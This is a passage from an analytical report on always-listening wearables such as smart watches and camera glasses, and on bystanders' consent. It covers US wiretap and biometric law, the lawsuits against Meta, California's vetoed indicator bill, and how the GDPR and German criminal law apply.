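Other systems capture people by default and let them opt out. *BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes one in which a bystander signals to nearby cameras and each camera blurs that person's face. The device checks that the signal comes from the same place as a detected face, so one person can't easily opt another in or out, according to Help Net Security's *What if your face could say “don’t record me”?*. The researchers tested the system on a Google Pixel phone. It needs no central database of faces, unlike Cardea, an earlier system that recognises people's faces and looks up their preferences.

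An opt-out signal, such as a raised palm, works only if the bystander knows there is a camera and the camera's maker has agreed to obey the signal. One glasses wearer in Wang's interviews objected that hand signals meant "transferring the burden to the victim", and none of the wearers chose such signals for public places.

Setting a preference once would be less work. In the survey by O'Hagan and colleagues, typically more than 70% of participants liked the idea of headsets automatically applying preferences they had set in advance. A phone could broadcast "do not record me" all day, including to microphones, which can't detect a palm gesture. But this would leave out children and anyone else without a phone. Unless a watch can separate voices, it is also unclear what it should do when one of six people at a table objects. If it stops listening, one stranger can prevent everyone else from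 getting notes, and if it continues, the signal has no effect.

Wang's interviewees gave their highest privacy rating to a method that turns recording off in places such as changing rooms, without asking individuals for consent. Researchers rated it 6.8 out of 7 and wearers rated it 6.0. Like the sign in Glenn Fleishman's gym, it sets a rule for the room. But satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another, and somebody has to decide which rooms to include. Most people would include a clinic but disagree about a café.

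### Arguments for capturing people without asking

The most common defence of these devices is that people who talk in public accept that others will overhear them. Defenders argue that nobody needs permission to listen to the next table, remember what was said or write it in a diary, and that a law requiring it would be absurd. They add that anyone who wants privacy can speak more quietly.

But people accept a human listener, who is usually visible, pays attention to one thing at a time and forgets most of it. Cox's watch gave him more than he had consciously overheard in the café, in a form he could keep and send to others. The argument is stronger for conversations the wearer takes part in, because someone who tells a friend a story expects the friend to remember it. It is also fairly convincing for a buffer that the watch erases after 15 seconds, but it does not support summarising a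 therapy session at home.

Another argument is that almost everyone already carries a phone that can record sound and video, and society has adapted. Digital Rights Watch's *Smart glasses are a covert surveillance regime in a wearable disguise* (2026) replies that a person filming with a phone is visible, so others can ask them to stop. About half of O'Hagan's participants were more worried by a headset than by a phone doing the same thing, for activities such as identifying people. Those who explained why said that a phone was easier to notice.

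That reply works for cameras but not for sound, since a phone recording from a pocket is just as hidden as a watch. A better reply is that someone recording on a phone has to open an app because they want a record of that particular conversation, and most people would consider it a betrayal to do so secretly with a friend. A watch that records on a schedule removes that decision, so its wearer can capture a hundred conversations without having wanted any particular one, and may not think of herself as recording anybody. The fact that some people already misuse phones is also a poor reason to make the same result automatic.

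The argument from disability is the most persuasive. A deaf person who needs captions to follow a conversation shouldn't have to ask everyone at a party for permission to understand them. O'Hagan's participants answered differently about strangers with accessibility needs than about other strangers. The paper is unclear about the direction of the difference, but the comments suggest participants were more tolerant of strangers with accessibility needs. One participant was happy to share movement data with "someone with visual disability".

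A need for captions justifies displaying speech but not storing it. Most assistive uses don't require storage, so they can work without consent to it. Memory loss is the exception. *REMORA* (2026), a voice assistant meant to help people remember things and live independently, has to store conversations and record who said what, because its users often want to ask who said something. Apple removed speaker labels from Siri Recap to protect bystanders, but the same protection would make REMORA worse for the people with the best reason to use it. *REMORA* treats a visible recording state, records that people can review and reliable deletion as requirements, and privacy was the first constraint that participants raised.

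Someone with memory loss may also find consent easier to arrange than most wearers do. If they talk mostly with the same ten relatives, friends and carers, asking them all takes two and a half minutes, and the wearer or their family can ask again every few months. Consent is more difficult for a paid carer, who works in the wearer's home and may fear losing the job by refusing. An agency could settle this before the work starts by telling carers about the device, agreeing on times when it is off, and offering another client to anyone who objects.

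## Recording and wiretap law in the United States

Federal law and the law of most states allow people to record their own conversations without telling the other participants. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least when the conversation is private. Legislators wrote most of these rules with tapped phones and hidden microphones in mind, and it is often unclear how they apply to a watch that summarizes what it hears during a morning in a café.

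### The federal Wiretap Act

The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intentionally intercept an oral communication, punishable by up to five years in prison, and lets the speakers sue. A court may award them $10,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater, without proof that they lost money.

Under the Act, speech is an "oral communication" only if the speaker shows "an expectation that such communication is not subject to interception" and the circumstances justify that expectation. To "intercept" speech is to make an "aural or other acquisition of the contents" with a device, and "contents" includes any information about the substance or meaning of what someone said. Listening with the naked ear is therefore legal. The Act exempts hearing aids that correct poor hearing to no better than normal. Live Rewind may not qualify, because normal hearing doesn't let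 anyone replay the last 15 seconds.

The most important exception, called one-party consent, allows a private person to intercept a conversation if she is a party to it or if one of the parties has agreed beforehand. When a woman chats with a barista, her consent alone is enough to permit a recording, and she doesn't have to tell him.

She loses this protection if she intercepts the conversation in order to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as fraud). Courts have read this limit narrowly. In *Caro v. Weintraub* (2010), a man secretly recorded a family conversation about a will on his iPhone. The federal appeals court in New York held that the wrong he intended had to be separate from the recording. The exception therefore protects someone who records a friend only to remember what he said, even if the friend feels betrayed, but not someone who records him for blackmail.

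The exception does not cover conversations that the wearer hasn't joined. If she sits typing in a corner while her watch records the barista talking to another customer, she is not a party to their conversation, and neither of them has agreed to be recorded. The same problem arises if she leaves a conversation and her device stays behind. Blaze (2026), a computer scientist who has long studied wiretapping, warned that the Act "could make it unlawful to leave your new iPhone unattended" while it records. If a phone is legally recording a conversation at a restaurant table, the recording could become illegal while its owner is in the bathroom.

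She still has two possible defences. One is that the strangers had no justified expectation of privacy. In *Kee v. City of Rowlett* (2001), police had hidden a microphone at a grave to record the relatives who visited it. The appeals court listed factors such as how loudly people spoke, who else was close enough to hear, whether they tried to keep the conversation private, and whether a listener would have needed technology to hear it. It ruled against the relatives because they had not presented enough evidence on these points. Two friends laughing in a crowded café would probably also lose, whereas a person on the phone behind a closed door at home has a strong case.

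The other defence is that the interception was not intentional. A wearer who schedules Siri Recap for the whole day means to capture conversations, but she may not mean to capture her partner's call in the next room. That is a decent argument the first time it happens, but a much weaker one if she reads the summary and leaves the schedule unchanged.

### States that require everyone's consent

States can set stricter rules than Congress. Section 632 of California's Penal Code prohibits using an "electronic amplifying or recording device" to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication unless all parties consent. The maximum penalty for a first offence is a year in jail and a $2,500 fine. The people recorded can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, even if they lost nothing. A wearer who recorded four confidential conversations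 in a day without consent could in theory owe $20,000. A company with a million customers could in theory owe $5 billion for one violation per customer, which helps explain why so many class actions cite California law.

The law's main limit is that it covers only "confidential" conversations. A conversation qualifies if the circumstances reasonably indicate that someone in it "desires it to be confined to the parties". It does not qualify if it occurs at a public gathering, or if the speakers could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that a speaker need only reasonably expect that nobody is listening in or recording. He doesn't also have to expect the other person to keep what he says secret. The barista's remark about his sister could therefore be confidential even if he assumes his customer will repeat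 it to her husband.

This definition could protect people less as always-listening devices spread. If half the customers in a café wear one, a court might decide that anyone talking there should reasonably expect a device to capture the conversation. A good indicator could also weaken protection for a single conversation, since a person who recognises the chime and keeps talking can hardly claim later that he expected no device to be listening.

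Massachusetts has no such test. Its wiretap law covers speech in general, with no requirement that the speaker expect privacy, and prohibits people from secretly hearing or secretly recording it with a device unless everyone has authorised this. In *Commonwealth v. Hyde* (2001), the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a motorist who had secretly taped the police officers who pulled him over. The police were doing their public duty at the side of a road, but the court considered this irrelevant, because the law prohibits all secret recording. (A federal appeals court has since held that the Constitution protects people who secretly record police working in public.)

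The Massachusetts judges said that the motorist could have avoided the problem by telling the officers about the recording or by holding the recorder in plain sight. In practice, the law there depends more on whether a recording is secret than on whether everyone agreed to it, so an indicator that people notice and understand would help a wearer a great deal. Someone wearing a watch that shows no sign of taking notes is in a much worse position, because even in plain sight the watch does not look like a recorder.

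### One café under four laws

Suppose a wearer's watch summarises her chat with a barista, then a conversation between two friends sitting nearby, whom she has never met. None of the three knows about the watch. The table covers the case where she has no criminal purpose and a court treats the summary as a recording or interception. Whether a summary counts as either is disputed.

| Law | Chat with the barista | Friends at the next table |
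|---|---|---|
| Federal | Legal, because she is a party | Illegal if the friends had a justified expectation of privacy |
| New York (one-party consent) | Legal | Illegal only if she counts as "not present" at their conversation |
| California | Illegal if the chat is confidential | Illegal if their conversation is confidential |
| Massachusetts | Probably illegal, because it is secret | Probably illegal, because it is secret |

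New York's law is narrower than its usual label, "one-party consent," suggests. It prohibits a person "not present" at a conversation from overhearing or recording it with a device when no party has consented. Someone wearing an always-listening device in a café could argue that she was present at a conversation one metre away at the next table. The people talking would reply that being present in the café is different from being present at their conversation. Even if the wearer won that argument, she would still have to comply with the federal Wiretap Act.

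In California, whether a conversation is confidential under section 632 of the Penal Code depends on whether the speakers can reasonably expect to be overheard. A barista who mentions his sister's illness in front of six queuing customers can reasonably expect somebody to overhear, but if the café is empty and he lowers his voice, the remark is probably confidential. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a television reporter wore a hidden camera while working among the cubicles of a telephone psychic company. One employee's claim under section 632 failed because the jury found that the employees could reasonably have expected others to overhear them. The California Supreme Court still let him sue for intrusion, a separate privacy tort, because people who accept that colleagues may overhear them have not agreed to be secretly filmed by a reporter.

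Section 632 therefore protects people at home the most and strangers in a busy café, who have the least chance to consent, the least. If a watch summarised a therapy session through a wall, the patient and therapist would have strong claims in all four rows of the table, at least on the question of privacy.

### Whether a transcript counts as a recording

Siri Recap and Live Rewind delete the audio after transcribing it. No appellate court appears to have decided whether recording law applies to a device that does this.

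Deleting a recording probably matters little under the federal Act, because the Act's definition of "intercept" refers to acquiring contents and doesn't mention keeping a recording. Someone who listened through a hidden microphone and kept no tape would still have intercepted the conversation. Because "contents" includes the substance of what people said, a list of key points is enough, even if it preserves none of the original wording. Congress changed "aural acquisition" to "aural or other acquisition" in 1986, so a wearer would also struggle to argue that she only read the conversation and never heard it.

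A manufacturer's best reply is that software processed the sound and no person acquired anything until the summary appeared. This is convincing for a Live Rewind buffer that the watch erases before its wearer presses the crown, because nobody learns, or could learn, what was said. It is much less convincing once the wearer reads the text, because she has then acquired the contents by using a device, regardless of how the software processed the sound.

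California's law gives companies more grounds for a defence. Section 632 refers to a device that a person uses to "eavesdrop upon or record". A company could argue that a recording, in ordinary English, is something people can play back, and that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. People may also legally write notes about their conversations, and a watch that produces 16 bullet points arguably does the same for them.

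A bystander could answer that the watch does record the sound, if only briefly, and that section 632 contains no exception for short recordings. The word "eavesdrop" would also be pointless if the law required a permanent copy. *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), in which a woman had asked her lawyer to listen on an extension while she spoke to her husband, offers some support. The California Supreme Court held that this could violate a related section. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an unannounced "second auditor", whether a person or a machine, hear it as it happens. On that view, the comparison with note-taking fails, because a wearer who writes down what the barista told her is repeating what she heard, while a watch picks up the sound directly and may capture things she missed.

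The bystander also seems to have the better argument in California, but the question is closer there than under federal law. In Massachusetts, the outcome may depend on whether a person who reads a machine's summary has "secretly heard" or "secretly recorded" anything, and neither phrase fits very well.

Legislators can settle more easily than judges whether rules on recording also cover transcription. Louisiana enacted a law this year that requires people wearing smart glasses to notify others in a direct conversation when they are "recording or transcribing", according to *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules* (Sataua, 2026). Wearers therefore can't avoid the requirement by saying they were only transcribing. The law has exceptions, and it doesn't protect people at the next table, who are not in a direct conversation with the wearer.

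### When the company is also listening

Most devices send data to a company's servers, so the company may count as a second listener. If it only provides a tool, as the maker of a tape recorder does, the wearer alone is responsible for the recording. If it counts as a listener, it needs permission too. Federal law lets the wearer give that permission for a conversation she has joined, while California law requires it from everyone in a confidential conversation.

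Federal judges in California have disagreed about when a software company is a separate listener and when it is an extension of the website that uses its software. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a company whose software recorded visitors' actions on a website as an extension of that website, because the company had only stored the data for its client and had not used it for its own purposes. The court in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) adopted the "capability" test, under which a company is a separate listener if it is *able* to use the communications for its own purposes, even if it has never done so.

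*Ambriz v. Google* applied the capability test to AI transcription in February 2025. Google's software transcribed calls to the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and suggested replies to the agents. The callers alleged that Google was able to use the calls to train its models. Google replied that its terms prohibited this without the client's permission, but the judge held that Google's ability to do so was what mattered and let the case continue. The judge found that the callers' allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, but did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

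Makers of always-listening devices fare differently under the capability test. If, as Apple says, even its own staff cannot get into its servers, Apple has an unusually strong argument that it is a mere tool. A plaintiff could answer that Apple writes the software and could rewrite it, but by that reasoning nearly every company would count as a listener, even one that had spent heavily to avoid it. Amazon promises to keep Bee's transcripts private, but Bee's optional shopping recommendations look a lot like a use that benefits Amazon. Meta has confirmed that contractors review some of what its glasses send, so it would probably count as a listener under either test.

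A lawsuit against Granola, which makes note-taking software for meetings, may be the closest existing parallel to Siri Recap. Granola runs on one participant's computer without joining the call as a visible guest, and the company says the software transcribes audio without storing it. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the US whose conversations Granola recorded, along with a smaller group in California. According to *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*, an analysis by the American law firm Barnes & Thornburg, all of their claims rest on Granola's ability to record meetings without notifying the participants. The claims include a federal wiretap claim and claims under sections 631 and 632 of California's Penal Code. Granola had not yet responded to the substance of the case when the firm wrote its analysis.

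Barnes & Thornburg consider the federal claim vulnerable because the Granola user is a party to the meeting and has consented. Plaintiffs in such cases sometimes argue in response that the company intercepted the conversation for a tortious purpose, such as exploiting private data, but a court that follows *Caro* would require a wrong separate from the interception. The California claims don't have this weakness. Section 631 fits an online meeting better than a café because it mainly concerns messages travelling over a wire or line. The barista's words travel through the air until the watch picks them up, so any claim he brought would depend mostly on section 632.

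False activations raise a separate question of intent, because the company may not have intended to record anything. Plaintiffs usually argue that the recordings are no longer accidental if the company knows its devices regularly mistake other sounds for their wake words and uses the recordings anyway. Apple and Google settled their cases over such recordings without admitting wrongdoing, so neither case ended with a finding on whether the recordings were intentional.

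### Voiceprints in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, restricts the collection of voiceprints, which can be made from recorded speech. It also covers other "biometric identifiers", including fingerprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Since an amendment in 2024, each person can generally recover only once from a company that repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way.

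To find a voiceprint, courts generally look for measurements of the voice that could identify the speaker, so an ordinary recording does not count. A device that only transcribes words should therefore fall outside this law, but one that labels speakers may be covered, because it has to compare voices to attach the right name to each sentence. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, a woman alleges that the meeting assistant Fireflies made voiceprints of participants who had never signed up for it.

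Apple has avoided most of this risk by leaving out speaker labels and not learning the wearer's voice. But the Illinois law could also discourage some of the better protections for bystanders. CONCORD, the research system that keeps only its owner's speech, has to compare every voice it hears with the owner's, so it may hold measurements of a stranger's voice for a fraction of a second before discarding the stranger's speech. A company could argue that this is too brief to count as collection, and the stranger benefits from it. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to separate voices at all, and the device would then transcribe everyone.

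### The lawsuits over Meta's glasses

Several people sued Meta within weeks of reports that workers in Nairobi had watched intimate footage from its glasses. Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed the first class action on 4 March 2026, in federal court in San Francisco. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart Glasses and Privacy* describes the case, which mainly concerned advertising. Meta had promised glasses "designed for privacy, controlled by you", and the buyers said this was false.

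Others soon made wiretap claims. The plaintiff in *Koshari v. Meta* (2026), a Florida man who had received the glasses as a gift, cited the federal Act and Florida's recording law. Two days later, Peter Canady sued Meta and its partner Luxottica under the federal Act and California's privacy law (*Canady v Meta and Luxottica complaint*, 2026). He alleges that the companies secretly disclosed customers' videos to contractors, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta, Luxottica Again Sued Over AI Smart Glasses Video Sharing* (2026) reports. By September, more than 70 people who had used the glasses were suing, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026).

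All of these plaintiffs had used the glasses. On 31 August, lawyers in the first case filed an amended complaint that added bystanders. Hong quotes its central argument, that a bystander who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded still "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". The complaint refers to recordings that Meta collects and stores and that people overseas inspect. MLex's *In US privacy suit over Meta AI smart glasses, amended claims filed* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege that Meta's software for hiding faces doesn't work and that workers who raised concerns lost their jobs. *Meta Hit With Sweeping New Claims* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the complaint puts the number of affected bystanders in the millions.

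The bystanders have a good argument about consent, since valid consent must be specific. But they still have to find a law that the alleged conduct broke. The original claims help them little, because those claims are about advertising that misled buyers, and the bystanders never bought the glasses.

Wiretap law covers only part of what the workers described. It protects conversations, and federal appeals courts have held that the Wiretap Act doesn't cover silent video. If the glasses filmed a woman undressing while no one spoke, she might need to rely on a tort such as intrusion. If they recorded her talking to her husband while he wore them, the federal exception applies as long as he validly consented to Meta's involvement. Her claim may then depend on whether he understood a privacy policy that she had no reason to read. California law would give her a right of her own, but only if the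 conversation was confidential.

Meta says it disagrees with the allegations in the amended complaint and will fight them. When the reports from Nairobi appeared, a spokesperson said that Meta's privacy policy discloses the use of contractors and that Meta filters the data first to protect people's privacy, according to Fortune. This answers the wearers better than the bystanders, since the wearers at least accepted the policy. Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, an article by attorneys at Barnes & Thornburg, questions whether privacy laws and product disclosures adequately address the risks to people who don't use the glasses. No court appears to have ruled on the bystander claims by early December 2026.

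A separate class action followed in October. A wearer alleges that his glasses recorded several of his conversations even though he had not said the words that activate the assistant, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. If he is right, Meta can't easily rely on his consent, because he never asked for a recording. But the glasses could have misheard him and activated by accident, so he would still have to show that they did more than that, or that Meta knew about such errors and let them continue.

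### California's vetoed indicator bill

SB 1130, a California bill by State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, would have required wearable recording devices sold in the state from 2028 to have a light, sound or other indicator that a reasonable person nearby would notice. It would also have banned products for disabling these indicators. Anyone who disabled an indicator, or who recorded people without their explicit consent in parts of a business where they reasonably expected privacy, could have faced a year in jail and a $1,500 fine. Companies that knowingly sold devices without indicators could have faced a civil penalty of up to $2,500, according to Sataua.

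Supporters of California's SB 1130 relied heavily on the story of a woman who realised during a Brazilian wax that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said the glasses were not recording, but the woman had no way to check. Consumer Reports cited this in its letter of support, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in late June. The group also doubted that California's existing law against secretly filming people in changing rooms would apply, because that law refers to a concealed camera and the glasses are in plain view.

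The technology industry objected mainly to the bill's breadth. The bill then defined a "wearable recording device" as anything worn on the body that could either record sound or video, or send the data it received to another device. A coalition led by the trade group TechNet pointed out that this included the headsets restaurant staff use to talk to each other. Read literally, it also included a heart-rate strap with no microphone. TechNet questioned whether a patient who filmed a card game in a doctor's waiting room and caught another patient in the background would be committing a crime. The group also argued that liability should fall on the person who records, not the manufacturer.

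The headset problem was real, but a better definition could have fixed it. TechNet's point about liability was weaker because, although the wearer decides whom to record, only the manufacturer can build in a light that lets people notice a watch is recording them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1130 on 30 September 2026. Sataua reports that he agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response" but thought the bill's definition was too broad. Including certain smartwatches and other common devices, he wrote, could cause "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also noted that California already requires consent to record confidential conversations or to record people in places where they reasonably expect privacy, as Austin (2026), in *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses*, and Sataua both report.

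Newsom's example looks unfortunate because Apple released two smartwatch features, Siri Recap and Live Rewind, for testing 34 days later. His point about existing law is correct but limited. Section 632 does not require a device to have an indicator, and people rarely sue over a recording they don't know exists.

SB 1130 might not have solved the problem of the silent watch either. The June version required an indicator showing that a device "is recording", so Apple could have argued that transcribing didn't count. The consent rule would probably not have protected the friends at the next café table, because Consumer Reports expected it to apply to places such as restrooms, locker rooms and medical examination rooms. The bill also exempted hearing aids and similar devices for people with impaired hearing, but a court would have had to decide whether a watch with Live Rewind was similar enough.

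Other states are still considering such rules. In October, a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill that would require visible recording indicators and bar devices from using biometric data to identify anyone other than the user. A visible indicator on a watch would alert people who can see the wearer's wrist, but not someone on the phone in the next room.

### New Hampshire's review of Apple's features

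New Hampshire is the first state to confirm that it is examining Apple's features. *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026), published on 7 December, quotes a spokesman for the state's Department of Justice, who said that its Data Privacy Unit "is actively reviewing this matter" and had been in contact with Apple. The department was concerned about technology that may "capture or retain audio of individuals without their knowledge or consent". New Hampshire has not said that Apple broke any law.

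Cox found only one attorney general's office that confirmed a review, despite the article's title. The office in Illinois encouraged affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not respond. Ilana Beller of the advocacy group Public Citizen told a meeting of around 80 state lawmakers and staff about the features. Her presentation was not an investigation either, though it may lead to new bills.

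Under New Hampshire's wiretap law, intercepting a private conversation without everyone's consent is normally a felony, but it is only a misdemeanor if the person intercepting it is a party or has one party's consent. If a woman's watch summarised both her conversation with a barista and one between friends at the next table, she could face a misdemeanor charge for the first and a felony charge for the second, provided the conversations were private enough and she acted knowingly.

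The state may not rely on that law at all. The Data Privacy Unit also enforces New Hampshire's consumer privacy act, which regulates how companies handle personal data, and its statement covers retaining audio as well as capturing it. Apple has a fairly strong answer on retention because its devices delete the sound, but a weaker one on whether people know they are being captured, because Siri Recap gives those around the wearer no signal. Apple has not announced a firm date for releasing the features beyond the beta, so it could still add a signal before most owners can turn them on.

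## Data protection and recording law in Europe and elsewhere

In the US, the legality of a recording usually depends on whether one or all of the people talking agreed to it. Some European countries have similar criminal laws. The EU also has a general law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers almost anything a person or company does with information about an identifiable individual, including collecting, summarising and deleting it.

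Whether a transcript counts as a recording could decide a case in California, but it hardly matters under the GDPR. A summary of a barista's remarks is personal data if someone can tell that it is about him, and the customer he was talking to can. It is less clear whether the customer or Apple has to comply with the law.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a private individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept a diary on a laptop would need a legal justification to write about their friends.

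The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, explained how the exemption applies to camera glasses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026). Under the statement, a wearer is exempt if she shares a video only with a relative or friend, or uses the glasses to translate a private conversation. She loses the exemption if she posts the video on a public account or wears the glasses for work. She then becomes a "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process the data, and must meet all of a controller's obligations. By the same reasoning, a manager who ran Siri Recap in a team meeting would not be exempt.

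A café is a harder case because of the EU court's 2014 judgment in *Ryneš*. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, put a camera under his eaves after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. Soon afterwards somebody shot out another window with a catapult, and the footage helped police identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was legal. The office found that Ryneš had broken the law by filming passers-by without telling them or getting their consent.

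The court rejected Ryneš's argument that protecting his home was a household activity. It held that a camera covering a public space "even partially" points outwards from its owner's private setting, so its use is not *purely* personal (the judgment is reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš*). Ryneš's system had no screen for live viewing, nobody else had access to it, and its disk recorded over old footage when full. These safeguards, roughly the kinds that Apple now advertises, did not bring him within the exemption.

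*Bringing data protection home* (Woods, 2014) suggested that the judgment might extend beyond fixed cameras to other recording devices that individuals use in public. If so, a watch that takes notes in a café is probably outside the exemption too. The wearer's best reply is that her summaries are more like a diary than a security camera. In her support, the court also accepted that letters and address books are purely personal even when they concern other people's private lives. This argument is persuasive for a conversation she joins, but much less so for one between strangers, which a scheduled watch picks up much as Ryneš's camera picked up the neighbours.

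The EDPB cites *Ryneš* for the principle that regulators should read the exemption narrowly, but its examples don't settle whether the exemption still applies when strangers are in the background. Hamburg's data protection authority takes the stricter view that a wearer loses the exemption by filming uninvolved people or by letting Meta train AI on the footage, according to *Smart Glasses and the GDPR* (Krempl, 2026).

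Losing the exemption doesn't make the capture illegal. The court said the law could take account of Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family. But a wearer who only wants to remember a chat has a weaker interest, and she would also have to inform the people she captures.

### What the company owes to bystanders

Even if the wearer is exempt, the company may not be. The EDPB says a manufacturer or AI provider is a controller when it decides the purposes and means of the processing, for example when it analyses a picture from the glasses to answer the wearer's question. Such a company should not rely on the wearer to inform bystanders. Apple's advice to "consider those around you" would therefore not be enough if Apple is a controller for Siri Recap.

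The argument that Apple only supplies a tool, because it can't see the data, is weaker in the EU than in the US. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a case about a Facebook page, that an organisation can share responsibility for data it has no access to. Apple chose what Siri Recap captures, how much the phone condenses it and which servers summarise it, so a regulator could well treat Apple as a controller.

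A controller needs a lawful basis for the processing. Three of the GDPR's six are plausible here:

- *Contract* covers what the company must do to provide a service to its customer. The barista has no contract with Apple.
- *Consent* would work if the barista gave it, but nobody has asked him.
- *Legitimate interests* requires the company to have a proper purpose, to need the data for it, and to show that the interests of the people affected don't outweigh it.

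The third is the only realistic basis for capturing people without asking. Apple's deletion of audio and omission of speaker labels would help it in the weighing, because they reduce the harm to the barista. A company that kept full transcripts for years would find the capture harder to justify. Either company would struggle to justify capturing people at the next table, who don't expect it and whose words the wearer doesn't need.

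The GDPR also requires controllers to tell people what they do with their data. A company that gets data from somewhere other than the person it concerns can sometimes skip this step if informing everyone would take disproportionate effort. A 2025 ruling by the EU court largely closes this exemption to makers of listening devices. The case concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras that, rather like Live Rewind, erased their footage after a short time unless the inspector pressed a button. The court held that such a camera collects data directly from the people it films, so they must get the basic information at the time. A short sign can provide this, with the details available elsewhere, but Siri Recap has no equivalent of the sign.

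Overheard talk can also include data about someone's health, sex life, religion, political opinions or union membership, which the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing. A company needs one of a separate list of exceptions, most obviously the person's explicit consent, and legitimate interests are not on that list. A barista who mentions his sister's illness gives the watch health data about her when she isn't there to consent.

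An always-listening device can't detect that a remark is sensitive until someone has made it. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice said that if a company collects data in bulk and can't separate out the sensitive items, a single such item makes the ban on processing sensitive data apply to the whole set. Applied strictly to continuous listening, this could make most ambient capture unlawful without everyone's explicit consent. Regulators may be reluctant to go that far, since people also mention illnesses in emails and video calls, but no clear ruling exempts companies.

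### The guidelines on voice assistants

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) cover devices that wait for a wake word. They remain the board's most detailed advice on microphones in shared rooms.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers it highly unlikely that anyone consents by accidentally activating an assistant. A company that finds such a recording while reviewing clips should delete it and not use it for anything. Companies usually can't justify human review or model training as necessary for the contract, because the assistant works without them. They also may not keep recordings indefinitely just because customers can delete them. These rules would have prohibited much of what reviewers described in 2019.

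The EDPB also says companies must inform everyone who uses the assistant, including guests and people who activate it by mistake, and admits that this "could be especially difficult to fulfil in practice". It wants devices to signal both visually and audibly whether they are listening and whether they are transmitting data.

The EDPB is cautious about speaker verification because it can subject other people's voices to biometric processing without their agreement. It recommends that a device check voices only when the user starts the process, rather than analyse every voice it picks up. That would be a problem for CONCORD, which checks voices continuously to leave bystanders out. Yet the EDPB's guidelines also encourage companies to ensure that a device records only the user's voice. Engineers can reduce this conflict by comparing voices on the device and deleting the result immediately,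 but the EDPB doesn't say whether that would be enough.

The guidelines fit ambient capture badly because they treat other people's voices as background noise that a device should remove, but the other person's half of the conversation is much of what a Siri Recap or Bee customer wants.

### Regulators turn to smart glasses

In 2026, regulators began testing camera glasses themselves. Hamburg's data protection authority took apart a pair of first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarers and examined what their app stored and sent. Its 53-page report, dated 10 September, combines these tests with a legal assessment, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. Reuter (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* that the authority found people could notice the recording light only to a limited extent and concluded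 that using the glasses is lawful only in exceptional cases. Meta had already enlarged the light on this model after the Irish and Italian regulators questioned the previous one.

The Dutch authority went further in November. After examining six models, it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use at present and urged venue owners to ban them through house rules (Soares, 2026, *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*). A week later, Dutch consumer and digital safety groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and stop Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. A ruling is due by 24 December.

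None of this advice or litigation has yet forced Meta to change the glasses. The EDPB's statement is not binding, but it gives companies a fairly clear idea of what regulators want. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, suggested bright lights, sounds, notifications on bystanders' phones or distinctive designs, and said the warnings should be "hard to ignore".

Soares reports that EU member states want the GDPR to explicitly recognise legitimate interests as a basis for companies to train AI on personal data. The European Commission had proposed giving people an unconditional right to object in return. The member states' version drops that right, so a company could sometimes continue despite an objection. Bystanders may lose less than it seems, because people can't opt out of a recording they don't know about, as Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares.

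### Germany's protection of the spoken word

Many EU countries also have criminal laws on recording, which apply whether or not the GDPR does. Germany has one of the strictest. Section 201 of its Criminal Code makes it an offence to record someone's "non-publicly spoken word" without permission, punishable by a fine or up to three years in prison. Taking part in the conversation is no defence, so the rule resembles all-party consent in California. The section also prohibits using a listening device to hear private speech not intended for the listener.

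The two offences would protect people in a café differently. The barista intends his remark for the customer, so only the ban on recording protects him, and the customer's lawyer would argue, as in California, that transcribing is not recording. The friends at the next table did not intend their words for her, so the ban on listening devices could protect them too, if reading a summary counts as listening. Both offences also require the speech to be non-public. German courts have disagreed about whether people lose this protection when passers-by can easily hear them, mostly in cases about citizens who recorded the police. Prosecutors normally act only if the victim files a complaint, and a person who never learns of the summary can't file one.

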